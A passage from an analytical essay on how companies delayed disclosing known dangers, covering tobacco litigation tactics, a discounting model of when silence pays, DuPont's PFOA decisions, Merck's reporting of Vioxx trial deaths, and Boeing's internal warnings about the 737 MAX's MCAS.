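One of the tobacco companies' tools was attorney-client privilege, which lets people ask a lawyer for advice without fear that a court will make them reveal it. Guardino (2006) explains in *How challenges to tobacco industry attorney-client privilege claims can positively impact* that passing an ordinary document through a lawyer's hands does not make it privileged. The companies tried to make scientific documents privileged by putting lawyers in charge of the science. According to Bero, in *Tobacco industry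 manipulation of research*, Brown & Williamson's lawyers devised ways to screen scientific reports from affiliated companies so that privilege would cover them. Law firms also paid for research directly. In 1986, Brown & Williamson's counsel, J. Kendrick Wells, advised that British American Tobacco should "cease producing information" abroad that might help plaintiffs.

Even a weak claim of privilege delays disclosure, because the other side has to challenge a document it cannot read. Minnesota's lawyers relied on an exception for communications that further a crime or fraud, and winning that argument took most of the lawsuit. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *RICO Privilege Downgrades Collection* records that the companies in the federal case dropped their claims over many documents once the government challenged them. That suggests a judge would have rejected many of the claims. Other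 claims were stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Reverses Ruling on Tobacco Memo* describes an appeals court siding with British American Tobacco over one memo, ten years after the first leak.

Some papers no longer existed by the time anyone asked for them. The U.S. Department of Justice says that in July 2004 the court partly granted its request to sanction Philip Morris for destroying evidence.

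Protective orders often cover trade secrets such as marketing plans and research budgets, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents*. In the tobacco cases, they stopped plaintiffs from sharing the documents they obtained, so each new plaintiff had to fight for the same papers again, at great expense. In 1988, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds boasted that the company had won its cases by making the opposing lawyer spend all of his money.

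Sealed settlements did little for the tobacco companies, because until the 1990s the companies had never paid a smoker anything. They matter more in other industries, where a company may offer an injured customer extra money to stay silent. The customer and the lawyer both gain by accepting, but the next person to be hurt would have benefited from the warning and has no say in the agreement.

Courts seal few settlements in federal lawsuits overall, but they often seal evidence in large product-defect cases, the kind most likely to contain an internal warning. Reagan and colleagues (2004), in *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, searched 288,846 civil cases for the federal courts' research agency and found sealed settlements in 1,270, or 0.44 percent. That figure leaves out most confidential settlements, because the parties usually don't file them with the court. Reuters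 (2019), in *How Judges Added to the Grim Toll of Opioids*, examined 115 of the largest groups of lawsuits over defective products and found that judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of them.

### When silence pays

Suppose a company knows of a danger and can either disclose it now or keep quiet. Considering only the money, silence pays if

G > q × L / (1 + r)^T

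where G is the gain from delay, q is the chance of exposure, L is the liability the company will then have to pay, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the number of years until payment. The division by (1 + r)^T reflects the fact that money due in the distant future costs less today, since the company can invest it in the meantime.

Suppose a company would gain $100 million by hiding a warning, with a 60 percent chance of exposure and a $500 million liability if exposed. If it had to pay immediately, the expected cost would be 0.6 × 500 = $300 million, three times the gain. At a discount rate of 8 percent, a five-year delay would reduce that cost to 300 / 1.47, or about $204 million, and a 20-year delay would reduce it to 300 / 4.66, or about $64 million. Silence becomes profitable when the delay is longer than a little over 14 years.

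At this discount rate, nine more years of delay halve the expected cost, just as halving the liability would. Lawyers who can delay a case are therefore worth a great deal. Raising the penalty to $1 billion, double the current liability, would make silence unprofitable even at 20 years, but it would also double the value of every further year of delay. A company that expects to pay in five years would save about $30 million by delaying one more year, instead of $15 million.

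The formula holds L fixed, although a dangerous product usually hurts more people the longer it stays on sale. If the liability grows by 8 percent a year, the growth cancels the discount, so delay no longer makes the penalty cheaper. Courts could produce the same effect by adding compound interest to damages from the date of the harm. The formula also leaves out any lawsuits that an early confession would bring, so it often understates the appeal of silence.

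### DuPont and PFOA

The best-documented example of this calculation is the chemical company DuPont, which made Teflon in West Virginia from 1951 to 2013 using PFOA, a toxic chemical that does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2025) used documents from lawsuits to work out what the company knew and what its choices were worth.

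By the early 1960s, DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1981 the supplier, 3M, reported eye and nostril defects in the offspring of exposed rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven employees who had worked with the chemical while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but told neither the regulator nor the neighbours. In 1984 it sent employees to quietly collect tap water from the surrounding area, and found PFOA in the samples.

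Executives met that May to consider whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn off the waste, or continue as before. They continued as before, and the company doubled production. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all at 1984 values. DuPont eventually paid more than $1 billion in penalties, almost all between 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 9.8 percent a year, those penalties were worth about $100 million in 1984. Going without the incinerator was therefore profitable if the executives thought the chance of being caught and punished was below about 19 percent.

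DuPont was deciding whether to pollute as well as whether to disclose, but its chance of being punished was low only while outsiders knew nothing. In 1994 it numbered the copies of a memo on PFOA so that it could collect and shred them. The public began to learn of the problem in the early 2000s, some 20 years after the company's chief medical officer had alerted a vice president. It learned only because a farming family whose cattle had died sued DuPont.

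Shapira and Zingales argue that DuPont executives in 1984 would have put the chance of punishment below 19 percent. They have good evidence that detection was rare. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that reported chemical risks late, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. Their other argument, that four lucky events led to DuPont's punishment, is weaker. One of these events was that managers wrote candid emails on early BlackBerrys without realising that company servers kept copies. Four independent events, each with a 50 percent chance, would all happen only about 6 percent of the time. But almost any chain of events looks unlikely afterwards, and an executive in 1984 had to worry about exposure by any route.

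By their figures, if every penalty had arrived ten years sooner, the total would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of punishment was below 7.4 percent. For penalties arriving 20 years sooner, they put the total at $746 million, but their own discount rate yields about $650 million.

The delay helped the executives even more than it helped the company. By the time the press took up the story in 2003, 19 of the 29 members of DuPont's 1984 board had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales found no sign that the coverage had damaged the reputations of the executives behind the decision.

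### Why silence does not give a company away

Economic theory suggests that this kind of secrecy ought to fail, because customers should take silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* both made this argument in 1981.

In a simple model, products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. Each maker knows its product's score and can prove it or say nothing, but cannot fake it. If every maker kept quiet, buyers would assume a score of 50, so any maker with a better product would publish its score. Buyers would then realise that the remaining products averaged 25, which would give makers with scores between 25 and 50 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the maker of the worst product has nothing to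 gain by publishing, so buyers can assume that a silent maker's product has the lowest score.

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument breaks down when buyers cannot tell whether a silent company knows anything. Suppose half the makers have never tested their products. Silence might now come from an untested maker, whose product scores 50 on average, or from a tested one with something to hide. If tested makers hide every score below x, buyers value a silent product at the average for the whole silent group. A maker whose score is exactly x gains nothing either way, so x must equal that average:

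x = [0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [0.5 + 0.5 × (x/100)]

The cut-off is about 41, so a maker that knows its product scores 5 can keep quiet and buyers will treat the product as a 41. If buyers believe that 90 percent of makers have tested, the cut-off falls to 24, and at 99 percent to 9. Bad news is therefore easiest to hide when outsiders have no idea whether anyone has looked for it.

The theory fits DuPont's neighbours, most of whom had never heard of PFOA and so had no reason to wonder why the company said nothing about it. It fits cigarettes less well. Smokers knew that the companies were paying for research, because the Frank Statement had promised it, and they could have drawn conclusions from the lack of reassuring results. But the companies said publicly that the case against smoking was unproven, and nobody outside could check what their own scientists thought. Grossman and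 Milgrom assume that a company may withhold the truth but cannot misstate it.

A company can also keep a danger hidden by never testing for it, and a law that requires it to publish test results may make that more tempting.

### Did anyone do the sum?

The inequality shows when silence would be profitable, but a company can profit from silence that nobody planned. Shapira and Zingales found no document in which DuPont's executives weighed the cost of an incinerator against the odds of being caught. They caution that the files do not necessarily show a conscious decision to harm anyone. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a hazard at low, long-term exposure, although it left out key details. After questioning DuPont's chief executive, the lawyer who fought the company thought the executive had not known how bad the evidence was. This looks less like calculation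 and more like the structural secrecy that kept the O-ring problems from NASA's senior officials.

Sincere doubt may also explain some of the tobacco companies' behaviour. In 1995 scientists at Philip Morris privately questioned whether nicotine alone drove addiction, much as the company did in public, though they could have doubted this and still believed that cigarettes were addictive. The industry also taught its doubts to its own staff, through employee booklets and a two-day course called the College of Tobacco Knowledge. By the 1980s many employees may have believed the industry's public position, even if the people who first adopted it had not.

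The tobacco lawyers, however, clearly did calculate. In his letter, Hardy named the liability and explained how the files would create it. In 1980 Wells proposed that British American Tobacco urge smokers to be moderate, so that if the courts later turned against the industry, the company could say it had given this advice since "way back in 1980". He was preparing for lawsuits that might be decades away. Liggett, the smallest of the defendants, was the first company to break ranks, when its owner made a deal to testify against the others. Kessler later found Liggett not liable, so cooperation probably served it better than silence would have.

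Nobody in 1954 could have estimated q or T with confidence, but the companies did not need to, because they kept winning in court. For about 40 years, each verdict in their favour gave managers a reason to stay silent, much as each safe landing reassured NASA about the O-rings.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Faster or larger penalties can sway lawyers who are already weighing them, but will have much less effect on executives who have never seen the evidence. Shapira and Zingales therefore also want courts to hold directors responsible for failing to ask about serious risks. They would pay employees who report pollution, too, although money is only one reason insiders speak up.

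## Warnings disclosed only in part: Merck and Vioxx

In June 2000, Merck sent the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures showing that patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller. It published most of the figures that November, but with a reassuring explanation that its own head of research privately doubted. In 2001 it also gave the FDA a count of deaths in two other trials that made Vioxx look much safer than the count by Merck's own statistician did. Partial disclosure is harder to date than the tobacco companies' silence, because the public saw some of the figures years before it learned how Merck's staff interpreted them.

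### Two explanations for one result

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a painkiller for arthritis. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces inflammation. Blocking COX-1 can make the stomach bleed but also makes blood less likely to clot, which is why aspirin helps prevent heart attacks. Vioxx blocked only COX-2, so it was easier on the stomach but gave the heart no protection. It could also do harm by reducing the body's supply of prostacyclin, which widens blood vessels and restrains clotting.

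Merck's staff discussed Vioxx's possible heart risks before the drug went on sale. Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* reports that company emails from 1996 mentioned a "substantial chance" of significantly higher heart attack rates among patients on Vioxx. On 25 February 1997, Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, warned colleagues that if they barred trial patients from taking aspirin, they would see more blood clots and "kill the drug". Alise Reicin, a company scientist, suggested leaving out patients with heart disease so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident".

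The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. That year Merck began VIGOR, a trial meant to show that the drug was easier on the stomach. Investigators gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or Vioxx, with Vioxx given at twice the dose approved for osteoarthritis. They excluded people who needed aspirin for their hearts. Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 0.5 percent of its users had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of those on naproxen.

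Nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, so the trial could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation, although an FDA reviewer pointed out that no placebo-controlled trial supported it. To produce the fivefold difference in heart attacks on its own, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of them. If it prevented about 30 percent, as aspirin does, the rate on Vioxx would have been only 1.4 times the rate on naproxen (1 / 0.7). VIGOR's patients had few heart attacks, so the true ratio could have been well below five, but naproxen was unlikely to explain the whole difference.

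Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research laboratories, was worried as soon as he saw the results. On 9 March 2000 he wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there" and that the problem was "mechanism based as we worried it was", meaning that it came from the way the drug worked. A month later, Merck issued a news release about the drug's "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*. In January 2001 Scolnick told the chief executive that nobody could prove that naproxen accounted for all of the difference.

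The VIGOR article in the New England Journal of Medicine made the heart attacks easy to overlook. It gave the risk of stomach problems on Vioxx relative to naproxen, but reversed the comparison for heart attacks and reported a relative risk of 0.2. It also omitted three heart attacks in the Vioxx group, which lowered the risk on Vioxx from 5 times the risk on naproxen to 4.25 times. When the journal's editors objected in December 2005, its authors replied that the three cases did not change their conclusions.

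An FDA advisory committee discussed the heart attacks at a public meeting in February 2001 and recommended adding them to the drug's label. Berman describes considerable resistance from Merck. The warning appeared in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the trial's results, according to the dates in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018). Merck's sales representatives had a 16-page guide, "Dodge Ball Vioxx", in which the model answer to doctors' questions about safety was "DODGE!". A lawyer for Merck denied that the company trained its representatives to avoid questions.

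### How 34 deaths against 12 became 29 against 17

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease, and these trials did have placebo groups. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) uses documents from lawsuits to compare what Merck knew about deaths in two of these trials with what it told the FDA. Study 091 followed 692 people with Alzheimer's disease for a year. Study 078 followed 1,457 older people with mild memory problems for up to four years.

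On 8 April 2001 one of Merck's statisticians combined the results of the two trials in an internal memo. Of the 1,069 people assigned to Vioxx, 34 had died, compared with 12 of the 1,078 assigned to a placebo. After adjustment for age and sex, people in the Vioxx group were dying at about three times the rate of those in the placebo group (hazard ratio 2.99, 95 percent confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). In July Merck sent the FDA a safety report on the same trials, which listed 29 deaths in the Vioxx group and 17 in the placebo group. Merck concluded in the report that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk.

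The memo used intention-to-treat counting, which keeps every patient in their assigned group even if they stop taking the tablets. On-treatment counting includes only events that happen while a patient is taking the drug or shortly afterwards, in this case within 14 days of stopping. If a man assigned to Vioxx develops chest pain, stops taking the drug and dies two months later, intention-to-treat counting includes his death in the Vioxx group, but on-treatment counting leaves it out.

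If a drug is dangerous only while it is in the body, on-treatment counting makes the harm easier to detect by leaving out deaths long after the last dose. But if the damage lasts, or if the drug makes people ill enough to stop taking it, on-treatment counting leaves out some of the deaths the drug caused. Merck's own plan for the Alzheimer's trials called for an intention-to-treat analysis of safety.

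| Deaths, Vioxx against placebo | Internal memo, April 2001 | Report to the FDA, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 091 | 13 against 3 | 14 against 8 |
| Study 078 | 21 against 9 | 15 against 9 |
| Both trials | 34 against 12 | 29 against 17 |
| Ratio of death rates, unadjusted | 2.9 | 1.7 |

Both versions count 46 deaths but divide them differently between the Vioxx and placebo groups. In study 078, on-treatment counting removed six deaths from the Vioxx group and none from the placebo group. In study 091, Merck instead counted deaths for three months after the trial, which added one to the Vioxx group and five to the placebo group. The gap between the groups shrank by ten deaths, from 22 to 12. On-treatment counting accounts for six of those ten, and the longer follow-up in study 091 accounts for the other four. Psaty and Kronmal note that Merck did not clearly explain in its report how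 it arrived at its numbers, so different cut-off dates might also have contributed.

Merck turned strong evidence into weak evidence without inventing a trial or concealing that one existed, and the change was larger than the death counts alone would suggest. If Vioxx made no difference, each death would be about equally likely to fall in either group. A split at least as uneven as 34 to 12 would then occur by chance about once in 600 times, and one at least as uneven as 29 to 17 about once in ten.

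Even the weaker figures worried the FDA, which asked Merck on 5 December 2001 whether the people overseeing the trials knew about the excess deaths and had considered the ethics of continuing study 078. Merck answered that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It added that the study had no safety monitoring board, and that the company had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites because it saw no safety issue.

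The choice of counting method cannot explain that answer, because Merck already had a clear signal under both methods. For a meeting on 6 November, a month before the FDA's letter, Merck had circulated slides that combined data from three Alzheimer's trials. In the combined data, the risk of death on Vioxx was 2.56 times the risk on placebo by intention-to-treat counting and 2.43 times by on-treatment counting. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first about once in 1,000 attempts, and one as large as the second about once in 67.

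Study 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people died in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. Its article on the trial, published in 2005, listed the deaths without a statistical test and described Vioxx as generally well tolerated.

Part of the excess in deaths among people given Vioxx in study 078 may have been chance, which would favour Merck. Of the 17 people in the Vioxx group who died after stopping treatment, 11 died more than 48 weeks after they stopped, compared with one in the placebo group, and it is hard to see how a painkiller could kill someone a year after the last dose. But the causes of death suggest that the drug did play a part. When Kronmal reanalysed the complete data, cancer deaths were almost equal, at 12 and 11, but 21 people in the Vioxx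 group had died of heart disease, compared with six on placebo.

### When the danger could have been known

Internal papers show when someone recognised a danger, but not how much earlier they could have recognised it. A cumulative meta-analysis can show this by adding every relevant trial one at a time, in the order the data became available, and recalculating the combined result at each step. The danger was knowable once the combined result became clear, so researchers can measure the recognition delay from that date.

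Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) published such an analysis, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, five weeks after Merck withdrew Vioxx. They combined 18 trials in patients with arthritis and similar conditions. By the end of 2000, 52 of 20,742 patients had had heart attacks, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.30 times the risk on a placebo or another painkiller (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33). Later trials barely changed the estimate. They also pooled 11 studies of naproxen and found that it cut heart attacks by about 14 percent, far too little to explain the extra heart attacks on Vioxx in VIGOR. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

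In 2009 Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and colleagues tested Merck's claim that Vioxx had looked no worse than a placebo. They pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials that included 20,152 patients, according to ABC News' *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall*, and counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by clots.

| Data available by | Risk on Vioxx relative to placebo | Probability of so large a difference by chance (P) |
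|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | less than 0.001 |

By this measure the evidence reached the usual threshold of 0.05 in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Jüni and colleagues' date is earlier, but most of their evidence came from comparisons with naproxen. An outsider could have done their analysis at the time, because it relied on published articles and FDA files. Ross's group, however, needed data on individual patients, including some from trials that Merck had not published.

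Medical records would have given a similar date. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, examined 3,218 British patients who had taken Vioxx and then had a first heart attack, stroke or episode of heart failure. When they compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with that patient's use in earlier months, they could detect the danger by May 2001, within two years of the launch. Detection took three years when they instead compared these patients with similar people who had stayed well.

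The two-year result is less reliable than it looks. While sales of a new drug are rising, patients are more likely to be taking it late in the period than early, so this kind of comparison overstates the risk. The estimate was 3.94 times the normal risk at two years, but 1.83 times over the whole period. The method that took three years avoids this problem, but it assumes the two groups of patients are otherwise alike.

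All these methods put the date between late 2000 and the middle of 2002, but a single date makes the early evidence look clearer than it was. Ross and colleagues' estimate for December 2000 had a confidence interval from 0.93 to 5.81, so the data were consistent with anything from a slight benefit to almost six times the risk. In Jüni and colleagues' analysis, Vioxx looked much worse than naproxen but no worse than a placebo (relative risk 1.04). The placebo trials had so few heart attacks that the true relative risk could have been as high as three, but someone who believed that naproxen protected the heart could have taken these trials as support.

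Repeated checking also produces false alarms. A researcher who tests a harmless drug five times as the data accumulate, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, has about a 14 percent chance of at least one. Researchers chose Vioxx for these studies because they already knew it was dangerous, but a regulator watching hundreds of drugs at once would not have known which alarms to believe.

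The cardiologist Steven Nissen's changing views show how the evidence looked at the time. In February 2001, as a consultant to the FDA's committee, he had Merck's VIGOR data and urged caution so as not to "overstate the issue of risk". That August, he and two colleagues published a review calling a trial of Vioxx's effect on the heart "mandatory". In 2009, he told ABC News that the danger could have been detected several years before Vioxx was withdrawn.

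A dedicated trial would have settled whether Vioxx caused heart attacks and strokes. Merck considered one in 2000 but saw no "compelling marketing need" and feared that running it would suggest a lack of confidence in the drug. The company could later cite a lack of conclusive evidence partly because it had decided against the trial. The evidence came instead from APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. Patients on the drug had 1.9 times as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on placebo. Merck learned this on 23 September 2004 and withdrew Vioxx a week later.

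### Merck's defence

Merck maintains that APPROVe was the first placebo-controlled study in which it saw a difference, and that it acted within days. Sweden's drug regulator also thought that no controlled data had shown a difference from placebo before APPROVe, and that Jüni and colleagues had left out relevant data, according to *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* (2005), a comment in Norway's medical journal. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, also found no conclusive evidence from large enough randomised trials before APPROVe.

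This defence is reasonable for heart attacks but hard to reconcile with the April 2001 memo. The Alzheimer's trials compared Vioxx with a placebo, and Merck's own statistician had found three times the death rate on Vioxx. Merck's statement is true only if "difference" means a difference in heart attacks and strokes, not deaths.

In a 2008 press release, Merck called the criticism of its Alzheimer's trials "just plain wrong" and said it had given the FDA complete mortality data. Psaty and Kronmal agree that the FDA had the data by 2003, but object to the two-year delay before that. In a letter reproduced in the Senate Finance Committee's *Grassley says new reports buttress effort for greater transparency from drug makers* (2008), Senator Charles Grassley asked Merck to explain the delay.

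Merck also complained that its critics had worked for the people suing it. Lawyers for Vioxx patients paid Kronmal as an expert witness from 2005 to 2007. Psaty had no part in the lawsuits, although he had testified about Vioxx in the Senate. In a letter to The Irish Times, *'Nothing is more important than patient safety'*, Merck made the same complaint about Ross and his colleagues. A paid expert has a reason to pick out the most damaging papers and to read them in the least favourable way. But the counts of 34 against 12 and 29 against 17 came from Merck's own memo and its report to the FDA, and Merck gave no others in its press release.

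Merck's board commissioned a separate investigation by John Martin, a former federal judge, which took 20 months and cost $21 million. Martin criticised some employees' actions but concluded that management had "acted with integrity", according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Audit Claims Vioxx Execs Acted Responsibly* (2006). In the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, a securities lawyer said that such a conclusion from the company's own counsel was no surprise.

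Martin could still be right that the managers were sincere. They may have believed the naproxen theory, much as NASA's managers believed that the O-ring damage was tolerable. But not everyone at Merck believed the theory. In August 2001 Morrison, who had sent the 1997 email, described the company's analysis of its pooled trials as "wishful thinking, not a critical interpretation of the data".

### Which record was the first warning

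The emails of 1996 and 1997 are the earliest possible internal warnings, but they don't qualify under a strict definition. Morrison was predicting that Vioxx would compare badly with other painkillers in a trial, which could happen simply because the others protected the heart. The concern he stated was for the drug rather than for patients. The emails do show that Merck had a reason to check whether Vioxx harmed the heart. Journalists and lawyers have gone further, treating them as proof that the company knew of the danger before the drug went on sale.

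Scolnick's email of 9 March 2000 is a better starting point, because he was writing about heart attacks that had already happened and attributed them to the way the drug worked. The email also leaves some doubt, since not protecting against heart attacks would be a result of how Vioxx worked too. The statistician's memo of April 2001 is the first record without that ambiguity, because it compared Vioxx with a placebo.

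| Date | Internal record | Public by | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Emails on a "substantial chance" of more heart attacks | 1 November 2004 | about 8 years |
| 25 February 1997 | Morrison's email on blood clots | 1 November 2004 | 7 years 8 months |
| 9 March 2000 | Scolnick's email on VIGOR | 1 November 2004 | almost 4 years 8 months |
| 8 April 2001 | Statistician's memo on deaths | 16 April 2008 at the latest | 7 years |

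The first three became public when the Wall Street Journal published extracts, a month after the withdrawal. The memo on deaths became a court exhibit in September 2005, in a New Jersey lawsuit that made some of Merck's confidential papers public. Newspapers reported its substance when Psaty and Kronmal published their article (KFF Health News, *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*). Merck also gave Congress more than 20,000 pages, according to Waxman's *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (2005). Lawyers in an Australian lawsuit later read out emails about doctors whom the company wanted to "neutralise" (BMJ, *Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to “neutralise” and “discredit” doctors*).

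The longer lag is the better measure, for the same reason as in the tobacco cases, although Merck could fairly object that the heart attack figures from VIGOR were public by November 2000, eight months after Scolnick's email. Doctors who read the article learned that naproxen might protect the heart, but not that Merck's head of research thought Vioxx itself might be the problem. Knowing this could have changed what they prescribed.

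Scolnick ran the research laboratories himself, so his warning was not delayed by escalation. In the Alzheimer's trials, the delay came later, in reporting the deaths outside the company. The FDA waited about two years for the full count, and the public waited almost five more. The first two years of delay put more patients at risk, but the last few did not, because Vioxx was by then off the market.

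A law that took effect in October 2007 requires companies to put trial results in a public database, within a year of the trial's end according to ABC News. The last patients in study 091 would have finished in about September 2000, so under that rule the deaths in the study would have been public by the autumn of 2001 instead of in 2004. The rule would not have helped the people in study 078, which was still running. They needed an independent board that could see the deaths as they happened, and Psaty and Kronmal think such a board would have stopped the trial early.

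## Warnings that stop before the regulator: the Boeing 737 MAX

Merck told its regulator about the deaths among people taking Vioxx late and in a misleading form. Boeing employees raised doubts about the 737 MAX that did not reach their company's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), until after a plane had crashed. Some Boeing staff whose job was to act for the FAA knew of those doubts. After the first crash, the FAA estimated how many more planes might be lost, but the public did not see the estimate for a year.

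### MCAS

The MAX was an update of a plane that the FAA had first approved in 1967. The MAX's larger engines and their position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could move the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS switched on when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, rose too high. The plane had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS relied on only one.

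A faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when the plane was flying normally, and do it again as the pilots tried to recover. They could stop it by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, but most of them had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

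Boeing had a strong financial reason to make the MAX seem familiar. In 2011 it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane, or $200 million on the airline's 200 firm orders alone, if pilots who already flew the older 737 needed simulator training. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

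### Certification by Boeing's own staff

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to check parts of a new plane's design against its rules on its behalf. These representatives know the design well, but the manufacturer pays them. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39 percent of those who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

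At first the FAA reserved the right to review MCAS, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing. Its certification engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash, according to an investigation by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General (Insurance Journal, 2020).

Delegation makes it unclear when a regulator learns of a danger. The delays below run until the FAA's own staff knew. On paper, a warning reaches the FAA as soon as an authorised representative hears it, but using that date would make the notification delay zero even if the representative told nobody at the agency.

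Authorised representatives failed to pass on one especially important test result. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will react within four seconds. An engineer described the test in an email of 1 November 2012, and Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four of the representatives knew about it. Boeing found no record of sharing those documents with the FAA, and said no rule had required it to.

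The test became public at a House hearing on 30 October 2019, two days short of seven years after the email. Michael Teal, who had approved the redesign of MCAS as the MAX's chief project engineer, told investigators that he learned of the test only in May 2020, more than six months after the hearing, while preparing for his interview.

Other employees saw parts of the same danger. In December 2015, a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data, but Boeing's test pilots discounted those concerns. An engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, unless a pilot fought MCAS and ended up with the stabiliser badly out of position, much as happened in both crashes.

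### Forkner's messages

The best-known warning is the hardest to classify. On 15 November 2016, after a simulator session, Forkner messaged a colleague that MCAS now worked at low speeds and was "running rampant in the sim", and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not say that anyone could be hurt, so on a strict definition the messages are not a warning. The emails about the test pilot and the single sensor are better examples. The messages matter because Forkner dealt with the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn, and he now knew that their description of MCAS was out of date.

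Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, a month before the second crash, but it did not tell the FAA about them until 17 October. They became public the next day.

### The alert that did not work

In August 2017, three months after the MAX first carried paying passengers, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the planes. The alert was supposed to appear when readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In 2015 a supplier's fix for another software fault had accidentally tied the alert to an optional dial, which fewer than 20 percent of the planes had. Boeing had tested and accepted the fix without noticing the error.

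Boeing opened a problem report about a faulty alert on 10 August. By 8 September its reviewers had decided that the fault did not affect safety and that the repair could wait until 2020, and an authorised representative agreed. On 5 October an employee argued for a bulletin to tell pilots "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after discovering the fault, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working.

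On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing then told the FAA about the alert. It had already delivered about 200 planes with the fault. The public found out from news reports at the end of April 2019.

Boeing had treated the broken alert as a routine fault, and the FAA later agreed that it did not make the plane unsafe. But the day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted the plane with a sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees, more than twice the difference needed to set off the alert. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The captain's log entry did not mention the stabiliser or the switches that cut its power, so the crew of the flight that crashed did not know how the previous crew had regained control. The House Committee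 on Transportation and Infrastructure thinks a working alert could have led the previous crew, and then the mechanics, to the faulty sensor.

### Pierson's email

Ed Pierson was a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 programme, to say that schedule pressure was harming quality and safety. "All my internal warning bells are going off," he wrote, adding that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing plane.

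Pierson and Campbell met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would halt production over such problems, and that Campbell replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept raising output. Pierson's warning was public by 11 December 2019, when he testified before Congress.

Pierson's warning about the Renton factory remains unconfirmed as an explanation of the crashes. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part from a repair firm in Florida, not one fitted at the factory. Pierson's first email reached a senior manager, so a better internal channel would probably not have helped him.

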